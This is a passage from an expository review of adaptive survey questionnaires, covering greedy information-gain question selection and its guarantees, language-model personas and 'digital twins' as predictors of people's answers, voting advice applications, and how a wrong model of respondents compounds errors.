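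Some adaptive algorithms end up asking everyone the same questions in the same order. Zhang and colleagues first assumed that answers are normally distributed around their predicted values. Under that assumption, an answer changes the estimate of a respondent's views, but the fall in uncertainty depends only on which question she was asked. The best order is then the same for everyone, and the researchers could compute it in advance. For a 2016 survey of Americans, it began with whether to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health care law. When they switched to a model that treats answers as ordered categories, the best question order depended on earlier answers. The health care question still came first, but the question on approval of Obama could come anywhere from second to twentieth.

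### How good greedy selection is guaranteed to be

Greedy selection has a well-known mathematical guarantee, which depends on diminishing returns. Adding a question to a short questionnaire must reduce uncertainty by at least as much as adding it to a longer one that already contains all the same questions. Mathematicians call this property submodularity. If *F*(*S*) is the expected information gain from a set of questions *S*, then for any larger set *S*′ that contains *S*, and any question *q* outside both,

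*F*(*S* with *q*) − *F*(*S*) ≥ *F*(*S*′ with *q*) − *F*(*S*′).

When questions have diminishing returns and extra questions never reduce the expected gain, a greedily built set of *T* questions gains at least 1 − (1 − 1/*T*)^*T* of what the best set of that size would. This fraction is 67% for five questions and never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Krause and Guestrin prove that a latent class model has diminishing returns when the aim is to identify the group, because answers are independent within groups. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e for every problem of this general kind unless P = NP, which would mean that a large class of apparently hard problems is easy.

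In the running example, question 3 provides 0.30 bits alone and 0.24 bits on average after question 1, as the theorem requires. But the theorem covers fixed short forms aimed at the group, and an adaptive questionnaire aimed at target answers differs in two ways.

First, the guarantee for an adaptive questionnaire requires a stricter kind of diminishing returns. Golovin and Krause (2010) prove in *Adaptive Submodularity* that adaptive greedy selection also gets at least 63% of the best possible result, provided that no answer raises the expected value of a remaining question. In the running example, a "no" to question 1 raises the value of question 2 from 0.26 to 0.47 bits. This increase makes adapting worthwhile, but it also means that the guarantee does not apply.

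Second, diminishing returns can fail when the aim is to predict target answers. Krause and Guestrin give the example of two fair coins and a target that depends on whether they match. Either coin alone provides no information about the target, but the two together determine it. A greedy system would therefore assign no value to observing either one. The running example shows a weaker version of this when question 2 is the target. Question 1 is worth 0.003 bits by itself but 0.015 bits after question 3, because the two answers together separate the groups in a way that neither does alone.

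Golovin, Krause and Ray construct worst cases in which a greedy system needs many times more questions than the best plan to find out which group someone belongs to, and the ratio grows with the number of possible types. They propose a different score that avoids this problem. It measures how much probability weight a question is expected to eliminate, summed over all pairs of types that belong to different groups. This score has diminishing returns after every answer, and the expected number of questions is at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times the best possible, where p is the probability of the rarest type. If the rarest type is one person in a thousand, the bound is about 15 times the best possible, which is too loose to be reassuring when the questionnaire is limited to five questions.

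The score also requires each type to have fixed answers, an assumption that *ReCAP* (2026) keeps in a newer proof of the same property. One could represent people who waver by creating a separate type for every pattern of answers they might give, but a survey with dozens of questions would need an enormous number of types. Wang, Wu and Zeevi consider the method unsuitable for their large set of personas, whose answers are uncertain. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) comes closer to real survey conditions. It proves that greedy selection can be nearly optimal even with persistent noise in the answers, as long as the underlying responses remain distinguishable enough. When they are less distinguishable, greedy selection can fail to find the informative questions.

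Wang, Zollo and colleagues assume that questions have diminishing returns under their language model, and conclude that greedy selection loses at most 1/e, or 37%, of the best possible gain. They acknowledge that training does not guarantee this property, but note that their error curves flatten as the number of questions grows. This is fairly weak evidence, since the average curve can flatten even if some pairs of questions are much more useful together than separately. The main practical argument for greedy selection is how well it predicts real answers.

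Guarantees are even harder to get when the profile is used to make a decision. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) proves that the value of information for decisions lacks diminishing returns even in models as simple as latent classes. For example, if a doctor needs three test results before changing a treatment, each result looks worthless until the other two are in.

### Language models as predictors and as writers

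So far, the bank of questions has been fixed, and a language model predicts how people would answer them. In the persona method, the model makes these predictions before the interview begins, so the system can score questions with ordinary arithmetic.

Wang, Zollo and colleagues use the model during the interview to score candidate questions. For each possible answer to a candidate question, the system adds the question and that answer to the text of the interview so far, then reads the model's new probabilities for the target questions. With 20 candidates, four answers each and five targets, one greedy choice takes 400 predictions.

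This works only if the model's uncertainty is realistic. Wang, Zollo and colleagues tested this with the game of Twenty Questions, where the system has to learn about a hidden object. They compared accuracy after three questions, chosen either at random or for their expected information gain. When a language model without special training scored the questions, its accuracy on the hardest targets was almost 15% worse than with random questions. The model they had trained on earlier question-and-answer records did much better with chosen questions than with random ones. This result is a good reason not to rely on a general-purpose chatbot to identify informative questions, even though it may write plausible ones.

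Language models can also write new questions. *Meta-Learning Information-Maximizing Personality Surveys*, a proposal without experimental results, describes one way to train them to do this. A model first learns from a large collection of personality tests to predict each person's answers. A search program then finds the sequences of existing questions that identify each person fastest, and the model trains on these as examples of good interviews. Next, the model simulates perhaps 10,000 people, who can answer any question. The search runs again on newly written questions, and the model trains on the best resulting interviews.

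No real person has answered the new questions, so if the simulated people disagree about one in ways that real people don't, the model will learn to ask it anyway. The persona method has the same problem. Researchers could check the most promising new questions on a few hundred real respondents before using them.

A model that writes questions freely will also reword questions it has already asked, and a latent class model overestimates how much information these rewordings would provide. After a "no" to question 1 in the running example, the latent class model would estimate that a rewording of question 1 provides 0.22 bits, slightly more than question 3, when the true figure is close to zero.

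### When to stop, and what each question costs

The simplest stopping rule is to ask a fixed number of questions. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* attributes another to Lindley, which is to keep asking the most informative question until the answers have provided a preset amount of information. Under a rule of this kind, the length of the questionnaire varies from person to person. Suppose the system in the running example stops once the entropy falls below 1 bit. Someone who says yes to question 1 is then finished, while someone who says no also needs question 2, and either answer to that brings the entropy down to 0.95 bits.

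The threshold has to allow for some uncertainty. Some computer scientists study questionnaires that stop only when the group is certain, but people's answers are too noisy for that. Wang, Wu and Zeevi note that two personas may remain indistinguishable even after the whole budget of questions is used. A system could also stop when no remaining question has an expected gain above some minimum. The example of the two coins shows that this can end the interview too early. All these rules rely on the system's estimate of its uncertainty, so an overconfident model will stop too soon.

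Past surveys can help set the number of questions. Zhang and colleagues found that, in the version of their system that adapts to earlier answers, predictions after five well-chosen questions were almost as accurate as predictions from all the other answers in the survey. They suggest that it may be worth stopping after five.

Computing time is a minor constraint when questions have a few fixed answers. Wang, Wu and Zeevi ran greedy selection on a laptop for 17,692 respondents, who each answered up to 86 questions. This took about 40 minutes, or about a seventh of a second per questionnaire. The fixed form took half a minute for all respondents combined.

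Lazy evaluation can reduce the work further. The system ranks the questions by their last computed value and recomputes the top one first. If that question still ranks first, the system can choose it without rechecking the others, because diminishing returns mean their values cannot have risen. *Probably Approximately Correct Greedy Maximization with Efficient Bounds on Information Gain* (2016) describes the method as much faster in practice, with the same choices. An adaptive questionnaire can use it safely only under Golovin and Krause's stricter condition, since otherwise a question far down the list may have become the best one.

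Open-ended answers take much more computation to plan for. A system can't list every possible reply, so it has to simulate many replies and, for each one, run a second set of simulations to estimate how likely it was. According to Rainforth and colleagues, the squared error of this standard method usually shrinks no faster than the two-thirds power of the computing effort, so a thousand times more computation reduces it by a factor of at most about a hundred.

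The larger burden falls on respondents, and it differs between questions. Krause and Guestrin allow for this by dividing each question's expected gain by its burden, though the simple version of this rule guarantees only half as large a fraction of the best result. In surveys, an important measure of this burden is the risk that a question will make people quit. When Zhang and colleagues tried their informative-first order on Facebook users, more people dropped out at the first question than under a random order or one designed by a survey expert. Three of the first four questions in the informative-first order were among the five that people skipped most. The expert's order put those three questions later and lost the fewest people over the first half of the survey.

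## How much a few answers reveal about the rest

To test a short questionnaire, researchers take people who have already completed a long survey, hide some of their answers, and let the system ask for a few of the others. Wang, Wu and Zeevi did this with 17,692 people from WorldValuesBench whose answers had not been used to fit the model. For each person, they hid the answers to the same five target questions and let the system choose from the same 86 others. The table gives the average log loss on the targets for four ways of running the questionnaire.

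| Method | 5 questions | 10 | 20 | 50 | All 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy selection | 1.019 | 1.006 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Fixed short form | 1.039 | 1.020 | 0.977 | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| Random questions | 1.033 | 1.022 | 1.010 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Graded response model, three scales | 1.044 | 1.033 | 1.015 | 1.011 | 1.006 |

The first three rows use the personas, and the last uses the scales of educational testing. The numbers are easier to picture as probabilities. After five questions, the greedy system typically assigned a probability of 36.1% to the answer the person had chosen, and the system with random questions assigned 35.6%. After 20 questions, the probability was 36.8% with greedy selection and 37.6% with the fixed form. With all 86 answers, it was 36.9%.

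Choosing questions well made a difference of about half a percentage point at five questions. Random selection needed ten questions to do about as well as greedy selection did with five, and 30 to match greedy selection with ten. The difference sounds more impressive when counted in questions only because results improve so slowly as questions are added. Zhang and colleagues found the same kind of plateau in American political opinions.

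The study also measures how far predictions are from the actual answers on the four-point scale. After five greedy questions, the system's average prediction had a root mean squared error of about 0.77 of a step. After all 86 questions, the error was still 0.75.

The fixed form was no better than random questions at first, but by the fifteenth question it had overtaken greedy selection. Its 20 questions also gave better predictions than the full 86. Since the 86 answers include those 20, a system that used the evidence correctly would do at least as well, on average, with all of them. Some of the plateau must therefore come from misspecification, meaning errors in the model of how people answer, and not just from people's unpredictability.

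### What the scores can be compared with

A uniform guess over four options gives the right answer a probability of 25%. Some of the improvement from 25% to 36% could come from knowing which answers are popular, because survey answers are seldom evenly spread. Suppose 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of people choose the four options. A forecast that gave everyone those same shares, without asking the respondent anything, would have an average log loss of 1.14, equivalent to a typical probability of 32%. The published tables start at five questions, so they don't show how much of the score comes from the respondent's answers and how much from knowing which answers are popular.

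The comparison with the scale models offers some indirect reassurance. Wang, Wu and Zeevi fitted those models to the real answers of more than 70,000 people, so the models have good information about how popular each answer is, but the personas still did better, by 0.025 after five questions. Part of that margin may come from the choice of questions, because the scale models select those that best locate a person on their scales, while the persona system selects them for the five targets. Once both have used all 86 questions, their choices no longer differ and the margin shrinks to 0.008.

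Small gaps between methods also call for caution because the researchers drew the five targets only once. With so many respondents, chance differences between people hardly matter, but five other targets might be easier to predict or might favor another method. On the smaller sample of 10,000 people they used for further tests, the same greedy system scored 1.003 after five questions instead of 1.019. That difference is slightly larger than the gap between greedy and random selection, so the methods should be compared only within the same run.

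### When the model of people is right

Wang, Wu and Zeevi also tested the method on simulated respondents. They picked a persona at random for each one and drew the answers from that persona's probabilities, so the system's model of people was exactly right. With these respondents, greedy selection beat the fixed form at every questionnaire length short of the full bank. It did as well with 30 questions as the fixed form did with 50. Its log loss fell from 1.089 after five questions to 1.006 after all 86, about four times the improvement over the same range with real people.

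So adaptive questioning works as the theory predicts when the theory's assumptions hold. But even with a perfect model and every available answer, the system in the simulation typically gave the right option a probability of only 37%, because the personas' answers are partly random.

The researchers then altered the personas to see which features mattered, again testing on real respondents. Merging the 2,058 personas into 50 average types raised the greedy system's log loss after five questions from 1.003 to only 1.012. Fine distinctions between personas apparently add little to a five-question profile.

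The spread of each persona's probabilities mattered far more. In one version, the language model named the most likely answer for each persona, and the researchers gave that answer 90% and divided the other 10% among the remaining options. The log loss rose to 1.218 after five questions and to 1.472 after all 86, which is worse than a uniform guess. Each answer that a persona fails to match cuts its weight by a factor of 27 relative to a persona that matches. A few accidental matches can therefore make the system nearly certain of the wrong persona, and later answers rarely correct this.

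They also tried sharpening the original probabilities by squaring and rescaling them, and softening them by taking square roots. Greedy selection did worse with either change, with losses of 1.052 and 1.098 after five questions. Wang, Wu and Zeevi take this as a sign that the language model's probabilities were already well calibrated for the purpose, but two large adjustments are a rather coarse test of that. With the fixed form, the sharpened probabilities did slightly better than the originals at five and ten questions, but worse from fifteen onwards. A milder correction, fitted to real answers, might well improve the system.

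### Rare opinions

How well an adaptive questionnaire predicts the average respondent may be a poor measure of how well it works. If most people hold the common view on most questions, a system can predict their answers fairly well without learning much about them. Its questions should matter more for people who depart from that view.

Wang, Zollo and colleagues tested this with OpinionQA, which has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on political issues from abortion to automation. They trained their language model on 70% of the respondents and kept 15% for the final test. In each of 10,000 trials, they randomly picked a test respondent, five target questions and 20 candidate questions, and the system chose which of the 20 candidates to ask.

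After four questions, the system predicted 60% of the target answers correctly. A language model trained in a more standard way, which asked the candidate questions most similar to the targets, got 50% right. The same language model with no extra training and random questions got 41%. These gaps are weak evidence about the effect of question choice alone, because the three systems also differ in training. Increasing the pool from ten candidate questions to 25 raised the system's accuracy from 59.3% to 60.7%.

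To isolate the effect of question choice, the researchers used their own trained model throughout and compared greedy selection and lookahead with random selection. Both did better than random. They then repeated the comparison using only target questions where the respondent's answer was unusual, with a probability below 30% in the population. The relative gain in accuracy was five times as large as for all target questions. In the two other datasets, which covered mathematics students and the game of Twenty Questions, it was more than ten times as large.

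A relative gain can look bigger because it starts from a lower level. Suppose that choosing questions well raises overall accuracy from 60% to 61.2%, a relative gain of 2%, and accuracy on rare answers from 20% to 22%, a relative gain of 10%. The second relative gain is five times the first, but in percentage points it is less than twice as large.

The result still matters because predicting the most popular answer would almost always fail on these questions, so any success has to come from what the system has learned about the respondent. It also suggests that average scores on WorldValuesBench may understate how much adaptive questions improve predictions for people with uncommon combinations of views, although Wang, Wu and Zeevi did not report results for them separately. Nobody can tell in advance which respondents will hold a rare view, so a system can't reserve carefully chosen questions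 for them.

### Recommending candidates

Voting advice applications are websites that ask voters about political issues and recommend the parties or candidates whose answers are closest. They suit adaptive questionnaires because the result matters to the user and many users don't finish. For the 2019 federal election, the Swiss site Smartvote had a full version with 75 questions and a rapid version with 31 that its researchers picked by hand.

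Bachmann, Sarasua and Bernstein (2024), in *Fast and Adaptive Questionnaires for Voting Advice Applications*, simulated a voting advice questionnaire that adapts to the user. Candidates fill in the whole questionnaire before the election, so the researchers had 1,912 complete sets of answers from members of the seven major parties. They used 290 of these candidates as stand-ins for voters. To each, they recommended 32 of the remaining candidates, which is the number of representatives the canton of Zurich elects. They measured accuracy as the share of those 32 who would also have been recommended using all 75 answers.

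The rapid version scored about 40%, meaning that about 13 of its 32 recommendations were correct. This is far above chance, since 32 names picked at random from some 1,600 would include less than one correct candidate on average. But a voter who relied on this list would see mostly different candidates from those she would get by finishing the questionnaire.

The rapid version ignores every issue that the user has not been asked about. Bachmann and colleagues used a model from item response theory to place each user on a two-dimensional political map, then predicted the missing answers from her position. Including these predictions in the matching raised the score for the same 31 questions to 47%. Choosing the questions adaptively, to leave as little uncertainty as possible about the remaining answers, raised it to 74%, or about 24 correct names. With only nine adaptive questions, the system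 matched the score of the rapid version, which asks 31.

These gains are much larger than the half a percentage point gained on WorldValuesBench, but the two tests measure different things. On Smartvote, the answers a user gives count directly towards her recommendations, and any method reaches 100% once it has asked every question. On WorldValuesBench, the system is scored only on questions it can never ask. A list of the closest 32 candidates is also a sensitive measure, because hundreds of candidates have similar views and a few changed answers can reshuffle them.

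The gains were smaller for the predictions alone. With answers reduced to agree or disagree, the map correctly filled in 77% of missing ones, averaged over different amounts of missing data, compared with 66% for giving everyone the average answer. The map also loses a lot of detail, because two numbers can place someone roughly in Swiss politics without identifying which of several hundred like-minded candidates agrees with her most often. Bachmann and colleagues report that a method which recommends candidates purely by their position on such a map would get only 16% of the list right, even after a user had answered every question.

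The largest doubt about the simulation is whether politicians can stand in for ordinary voters. Politicians have thought about these issues and belong to parties with agreed positions, so some of a politician's answers probably predict the rest better than an ordinary voter's would. They also had no chance to quit partway, so the simulation could not test whether informative questions drive people away, as they did in the Facebook experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

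Bachmann and colleagues called for tests in real elections, including of whether voters trust a questionnaire that differs from their neighbor's. Bachmann's *Adaptive Questionnaires for Voting Advice Applications in Practice* covers user experience and trust as well as accuracy. The University of Zurich reported that Smartvote planned to introduce adaptive questionnaires but had not set a launch date, partly because its server has limited computing capacity.

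### Five hundred answers instead of five

If five answers reveal only a little, a much longer record might reveal a lot more. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* with "digital twins", language models that each receive a long record of one person's answers and respond on that person's behalf. The records came from Twin-2K-500, which also supplied the personas used by Wang, Wu and Zeevi. Each record contained answers to more than 500 questions on background, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, which took people 145 minutes on average to complete.

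The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies on topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy, political donations and sharing misinformation. A total of 1,784 people took part, and the studies measured 164 outcomes. Each person's twin answered the same questions. For comparison, the language model also answered when given only 14 background facts about the person, and when given no personal information.

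The researchers scored the twins' answers in two ways. Accuracy is one minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83. The correlation, computed across people for each outcome, measures whether people who give higher answers also have twins that give higher answers.

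| What the language model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record, over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 background facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no language model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The long record did not clearly improve accuracy over the 14 facts, since the difference of 0.002 could easily be chance. Accuracy was only 0.014 higher than with no information. The record clearly improved the correlation, but 0.197 is still low. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. The model with no information has a correlation above zero only because some studies showed different versions of a question to different people.

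The two measures can disagree because a twin may rank people correctly and still get their answers wrong. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar backgrounds who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Given only their backgrounds, the model might predict 3 for both and be one point off each time. Given their full records, it might predict 3 and 5, which ranks them correctly but is still one point off for each. A questionnaire could use such a model to find the people most opposed to a policy, but not to record how opposed each person is.

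The 14 facts include political party, political ideology, religion and religious attendance as well as age, income and education. Several of these are short attitude questions, so calling all 14 demographics is misleading. Predictions based on them reached about three-quarters of the correlation achieved with the full record, which is fairly good news for short questionnaires. The next 500 answers added little, at least when a language model made the predictions.

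The twins' answers also varied less than the humans' answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a full-record twin's answers were closer to those of the model given no information about the person than to the person's own. The twins' answers systematically expressed more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring algorithms than their counterparts' answers did, and they tended to be correct on questions with a right answer.

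Twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Correlations were higher for questions about personality and people's dealings with technology, and lower for questions about politics and those where one answer is more socially acceptable. Much of a values questionnaire would be about politics and sensitive subjects.

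Changing the language model didn't help much. The best version, GPT-4.1 with its random variation turned off, reached a correlation of 0.232, and newer models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better. All of these are now well behind the strongest models, so the numbers may be out of date, but within the range Peng and colleagues tested, more capable models did not predict individuals better. Summaries about a tenth as long as the full records worked nearly as well.

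### Beating the average answer

Peng and colleagues did not compare their twins with the simplest baseline, which predicts that each person will give the average of other people's answers to the same question. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested this baseline on four datasets, including the one from Peng and colleagues. It uses no information about the person, but it beat the language model on all four. On the new studies by Peng and colleagues, for instance, the baseline scored 76.9 out of 100 for accuracy and the twins scored 75.8.

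The comparison is not quite fair to the twins, because the average is computed from other people's answers to the question, which the twins did not have. For a completely new question, no average is available. But a system that has a reference population's answers can compute the average, and would lose accuracy by replacing it with a twin's answer.

High accuracy scores are therefore weak evidence that a system can predict how individuals differ. To test that ability, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average answer to each question from both the people's answers and the predictions, then measured how much of the remaining variation (the variance) the predictions explained. They explained 4.4% for the twins in the new studies and between 1.8% and 10.8% for the four datasets. The highest figure came from four political attitudes in a 2016 American election survey. With only background facts,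 the model explained 2.2% in the new studies, half as much as with the full record.

The records contained some of the missing information, but the language model failed to use it. Ahn and colleagues fitted an ordinary regression to the same records, using other participants' answers to each question to learn which parts of a record were relevant. The regression explained 9.0% of the variation in the new studies and 15.4% in the original Twin-2K-500 survey, while the language model explained 4.4% and 5.3%. The regression had the advantage of learning from real answers to the questions it had to predict. An adaptive questionnaire whose question bank comes from an existing survey would have the same advantage.

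This may also explain an apparent conflict with OpinionQA, where training on other people's answers helped a great deal. Ahn and colleagues found that two language models trained on human answers had become worse at telling people apart, even though in one dataset their answers now varied almost as much as real ones. Another model, trained on 170 social science experiments, explained 7.6% of the individual variation in those experiments but only 0.7% in 40 new ones. A model from a different family without this training explained 1.8% in the new ones. Wang, Zollo and colleagues tested their model on new people but not on new questions. The training seems to teach a model how answers to particular questions are related, which may not help with questions that no one in the training data has answered.

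That is a problem for one of the main reasons to use language models, their ability to predict answers to new questions. Wang, Wu and Zeevi's personas can do this in principle, and their scores give the idea some support, but the personas' weights came from real answers to the same survey.

### How well people predict themselves

Inconsistency in people's answers limits how well any system can predict them. In Twin-2K-500, participants answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Ahn and colleagues used these repeated answers to find that 61% of the individual variation was stable and 39% changed between the two occasions. If the changing part is unrelated to anything a system could know, no prediction could explain more than 61% of the variation. The table compares this limit with the forecasts for the same survey.

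| Basis for predicting a person's answer | Individual variation explained |
|---|---|
| Average answer of other people | 0% |
| Language model with the person's long record | 5% |
| Regression on the same record | 15% |
| The person's own answer about four weeks earlier | 37% |
| Upper limit | 61% |

The 37% is the square of 0.61, the correlation between the two sets of answers, which is close to the 0.66 for repeated results on the short Six Americas questionnaire. The 37% falls short of the limit because the earlier answers were also partly shaped by passing influences. People's answers change for several reasons, from careless reading to a real change of mind. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), which uses a survey that many people took twice within ten days, points out that counting real changes as error makes people look less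 consistent than they are.

Most of what the language model missed was therefore stable. Of the 61 percentage points that were stable, 6 came from general tendencies, such as giving high ratings to everything, and the other 55 were specific to particular questions. For example, someone may support most government programs about as much as other people do but strongly oppose one of them, and still oppose it a month later. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific variation.

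The subject made a large difference. On ten questions about support for policies, the model recovered 13 of 56 points of stable, question-specific variation. On 29 questions from other tasks, it recovered less than half a point out of 50. A record that includes someone's party and ideology is more useful for predicting her view of a policy than for predicting her response to an unrelated psychological experiment. Questions about values are probably closer to the policy questions. This result is harder to reconcile with the lower correlations that Peng and colleagues found for politics. The reason may be that the two analyses used different questions and the new studies were often about unfamiliar situations.

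The same repeated answers show that comparing a system with people's consistency can be misleading. Studies often divide a system's accuracy by the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers. By this measure, the Twin-2K-500 language model scored 89%, which sounds close to human, but predicting the average answer for everybody scored 93%. An earlier study, which built simulated people from two-hour interviews, reported 85% on a general social survey. Without the score for the average answer on that survey, we can't tell how much of the 85% came from the interviews.

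WorldValuesBench contains only one answer per person to each question, so it provides no such limit. We therefore don't know how close a typical probability of 37% is to the best possible, though 20 fixed questions did better than all 86.

The 37% is probably the most useful number in the table for someone designing a questionnaire. One direct answer, even a month old, explained more than twice as much of the variation as a regression on 500 answers to other questions. If an attitude matters a great deal, the system should use one of its five questions to ask about it. Inference is better suited to the many remaining questions, where a rough probability is enough and asking would try the respondent's patience too much.

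## When the model of people is wrong

On WorldValuesBench, 20 fixed questions gave better predictions than all 86, a sign that the system's model of people was wrong. A model can be wrong in at least five ways:

- A group can be missing. The personas that Wang, Wu and Zeevi used are all based on Americans, while the people in WorldValuesBench come from many countries. A respondent whose views match no persona still gets a full set of group probabilities, because these always add up to 100%. The system can become nearly certain of whichever persona fits her least badly.
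- The groups can be right but their answer probabilities wrong. For example, a language model might estimate that 90% of a group supports a policy when only 70% does.
- Answers can be linked by more than the group, as when two questions are almost the same.
- The population can differ from the reference population. In the running example, a "no" to question 1 and a "yes" to question 2 gave the respondent a 79% chance of belonging to group B. In a town where the shares of A, B and C are 20%, 20% and 60%, the same answers would put her in B with a probability of only 63%.
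- The form of people's preferences can be wrong. Many systems assume that a person judges an option by adding up points for its features. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, give the example of someone who favors patients over 50 for an organ transplant but is indifferent to their exact age. No fixed number of points per year of age can reproduce that rule.

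### How a system becomes too sure

Suppose a population has two equal groups, and the system asks questions on which they differ. It assumes that 90% of the first group and 10% of the second say yes to each question. The true figures are 70% and 30%.

A respondent says yes three times. According to the system's table, each "yes" is nine times as common in the first group, so the odds that she belongs to it are 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. Each "yes" should actually multiply the odds by only 7/3, which gives 12.7 to 1, or 92.7%. The error multiplies with each answer, so the system's odds are about four times too high after one "yes" and 57 times too high after three.

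The mistake doesn't change which group is most likely, so it wouldn't matter if the system only had to assign her to a group. But it makes the system's predictions worse. For a fourth question of the same kind, the system gives "yes" a probability of 90%, when the correct probability is 67%. Its average log loss on that question is 0.83, compared with 0.63 for a system with the right table. That is also worse than the 0.69 it would get by ignoring her answers and always predicting 50%.

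### A bound on the damage

Wang, Zollo and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse a system can do with real people than in its own simulations. Let p(z) be the probability it gives to a target answer z, and q(z) the true probability. Then

real loss ≤ expected loss + √(M × χ²),

where the expected loss is the average log loss the system would have if its own probabilities were right, and M is the average of the squared log loss on the same assumption. The last term measures the distance between the model and the truth:

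χ² = Σ_z (q(z) − p(z))² ÷ p(z).

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard limit on sums of products. The real loss minus the expected loss is the sum of (p(z) − q(z)) · log p(z) over all answers, and the inequality caps this sum at the square root above.

For the fourth question in the example, the expected loss is 0.33, M is 0.54 and χ² is 0.57. The bound is 0.88, slightly above the real loss of 0.83. About nine-tenths of χ² comes from the answer "no", which the system gave a probability of 10% but which occurs 33% of the time. Because the formula divides by p(z), the penalty is very large when the system gives a very low probability to an answer that people do give, and infinite when it gives that answer zero probability.

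Wang, Zollo and colleagues conclude that good results in simulation are not enough and can even make the error worse when the model is far from the truth. A designer can't compute the bound in advance because q is unknown until real people have answered. By then it is easier to measure the log loss directly.

### How question selection compounds a mistake

Tang, Sloman and Kaski point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) that an adaptive system uses its model both to interpret the answers and to choose the questions. A wrong model can therefore keep the system from asking the question that would correct it.

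Here is a small example, with a budget of three questions. The table contains the system's assumptions.

| Group | Share | Attends services weekly | God is important in my life | Church teaching should not change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional believers | 25% | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Liberal believers | 25% | 95% | 95% | 10% |
| Secular people | 50% | 5% | 5% | 50% |

Only one number is wrong. In this town many secular people go to church for the music or the company, and 40% of them attend weekly instead of 5%. A secular woman who sings in the choir takes the questionnaire:

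1. She says that she attends weekly. The system raises the probability that she is a believer from 50% to 95%. With the right figure it would be 70%.
2. The system compares possible second questions. The one about God has an expected gain of only 0.17 bits, because her being a believer looks almost settled. The one about church teaching has a gain of 0.50 bits, because it separates traditional from liberal believers, so the system asks that. With the right figure the gains would have been 0.61 and 0.37 bits, and it would have asked about God.
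3. She says that church teaching should not change. Half of secular people agree, as do half of believers, so the probability that she is a believer stays at 95%. But the system now gives an 86% chance that she is a traditional one.
4. For the last question, a second item on church teaching with the same pattern of answers would gain 0.22 bits. The question about God would still gain 0.17. The system asks about teaching again, and if she gives the traditional answer, the probability that she is secular falls to 3%.

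If the system had asked about God instead and she had said that God was not important to her, the probability that she is secular would have jumped to 50%. A fixed three-question form built greedily from the same faulty table would have included that question, along with one on attendance and one on church teaching. A second question on teaching is almost useless for people who don't attend church, so the greedy method picks the question about God over it.

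The same thing happens with every churchgoer who gives consistent answers. However many people take the adaptive questionnaire, it will never record a churchgoer's answer about God, which would be the most direct evidence that the number is wrong.

Wang, Wu and Zeevi use this kind of compounding to explain why the fixed form eventually overtakes greedy selection on real data. Their tests with altered personas support the explanation more directly. For these, the researchers made the personas' probabilities too extreme in several ways, then ran both kinds of questionnaire on the same 10,000 people. The table gives the average log loss.

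| Persona probabilities | Greedy, 5 questions | Fixed, 5 questions | Greedy, 20 questions | Fixed, 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the language model gave them | 1.003 | 1.022 | 0.984 | 0.962 |
| The same, squared and rescaled | 1.052 | 1.005 | 1.094 | 1.021 |
| 70% on the likeliest answer | 1.065 | 1.080 | 1.121 | 1.106 |
| 90% on the likeliest answer | 1.218 | 1.029 | 1.399 | 1.291 |

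In the last row, adaptive (greedy) selection is behind by 0.19 after five questions. Both questionnaires use the same badly overconfident probabilities and update them in the same way, so the gap must come from which questions the system asked. With the original probabilities, which were reasonable, greedy selection was ahead by 0.02 at the same point.

### Lopsided samples

This is a case of a more general problem that statisticians call active learning bias. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the true relationship between two quantities is a parabola and all the observations come from one part of it. Fitting a parabola to those observations can still recover the whole curve, but a straight line will fit that part and be badly wrong elsewhere. More observations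 from the same part won't correct the error.

Sloman and colleagues tested this in a simulation of how people choose between gambles. Each of 200 questions offered a choice between not betting and taking a bet with some chance of winning one amount and otherwise losing another. The system assumed that people follow expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice under risk. When the simulated people did follow it, adaptive and random questions eventually led to equally good predictions, but the adaptive ones got there faster. The researchers then made the simulated people follow cumulative prospect theory, which describes human choices better. The adaptive system now predicted systematically worse than one that asked at random, over 100 questions and averaged across 1,000 simulations. The bias tended to be larger the further the simulated people were from the assumed theory.

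Fixed forms can have this problem too. Sloman and colleagues also found the bias when fitting straight lines to curves, where the system could have chosen all its observations in advance. The fixed form in the church example did better than the adaptive system because its questions were more varied, and a fixed form with five questions on church teaching would have done no better.

Tang and colleagues split the error of a wrong model into three parts. If *f* is the truth, *b* the best approximation the model allows and *l* what the system has learned, the average squared error over the target questions is

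average of (*b* − *f*)² + average of (*l* − *b*)² + 2 × average of (*b* − *f*)(*l* − *b*).

The first part is fixed once the designer chooses the model. The second comes from limited data. The third is positive if the two kinds of error point in the same direction and negative if they partly cancel, so the choice of questions can improve or worsen a wrong model's predictions.

They also prove an upper bound on the total in which the model's own error is multiplied by a measure of how lopsided the sample is. Each kind of question has a share of the targets and a share of the questions asked, and the measure is the largest ratio of the first share to the second. If 20% of the targets but only 2% of the questions asked are about work, the measure is at least 10.

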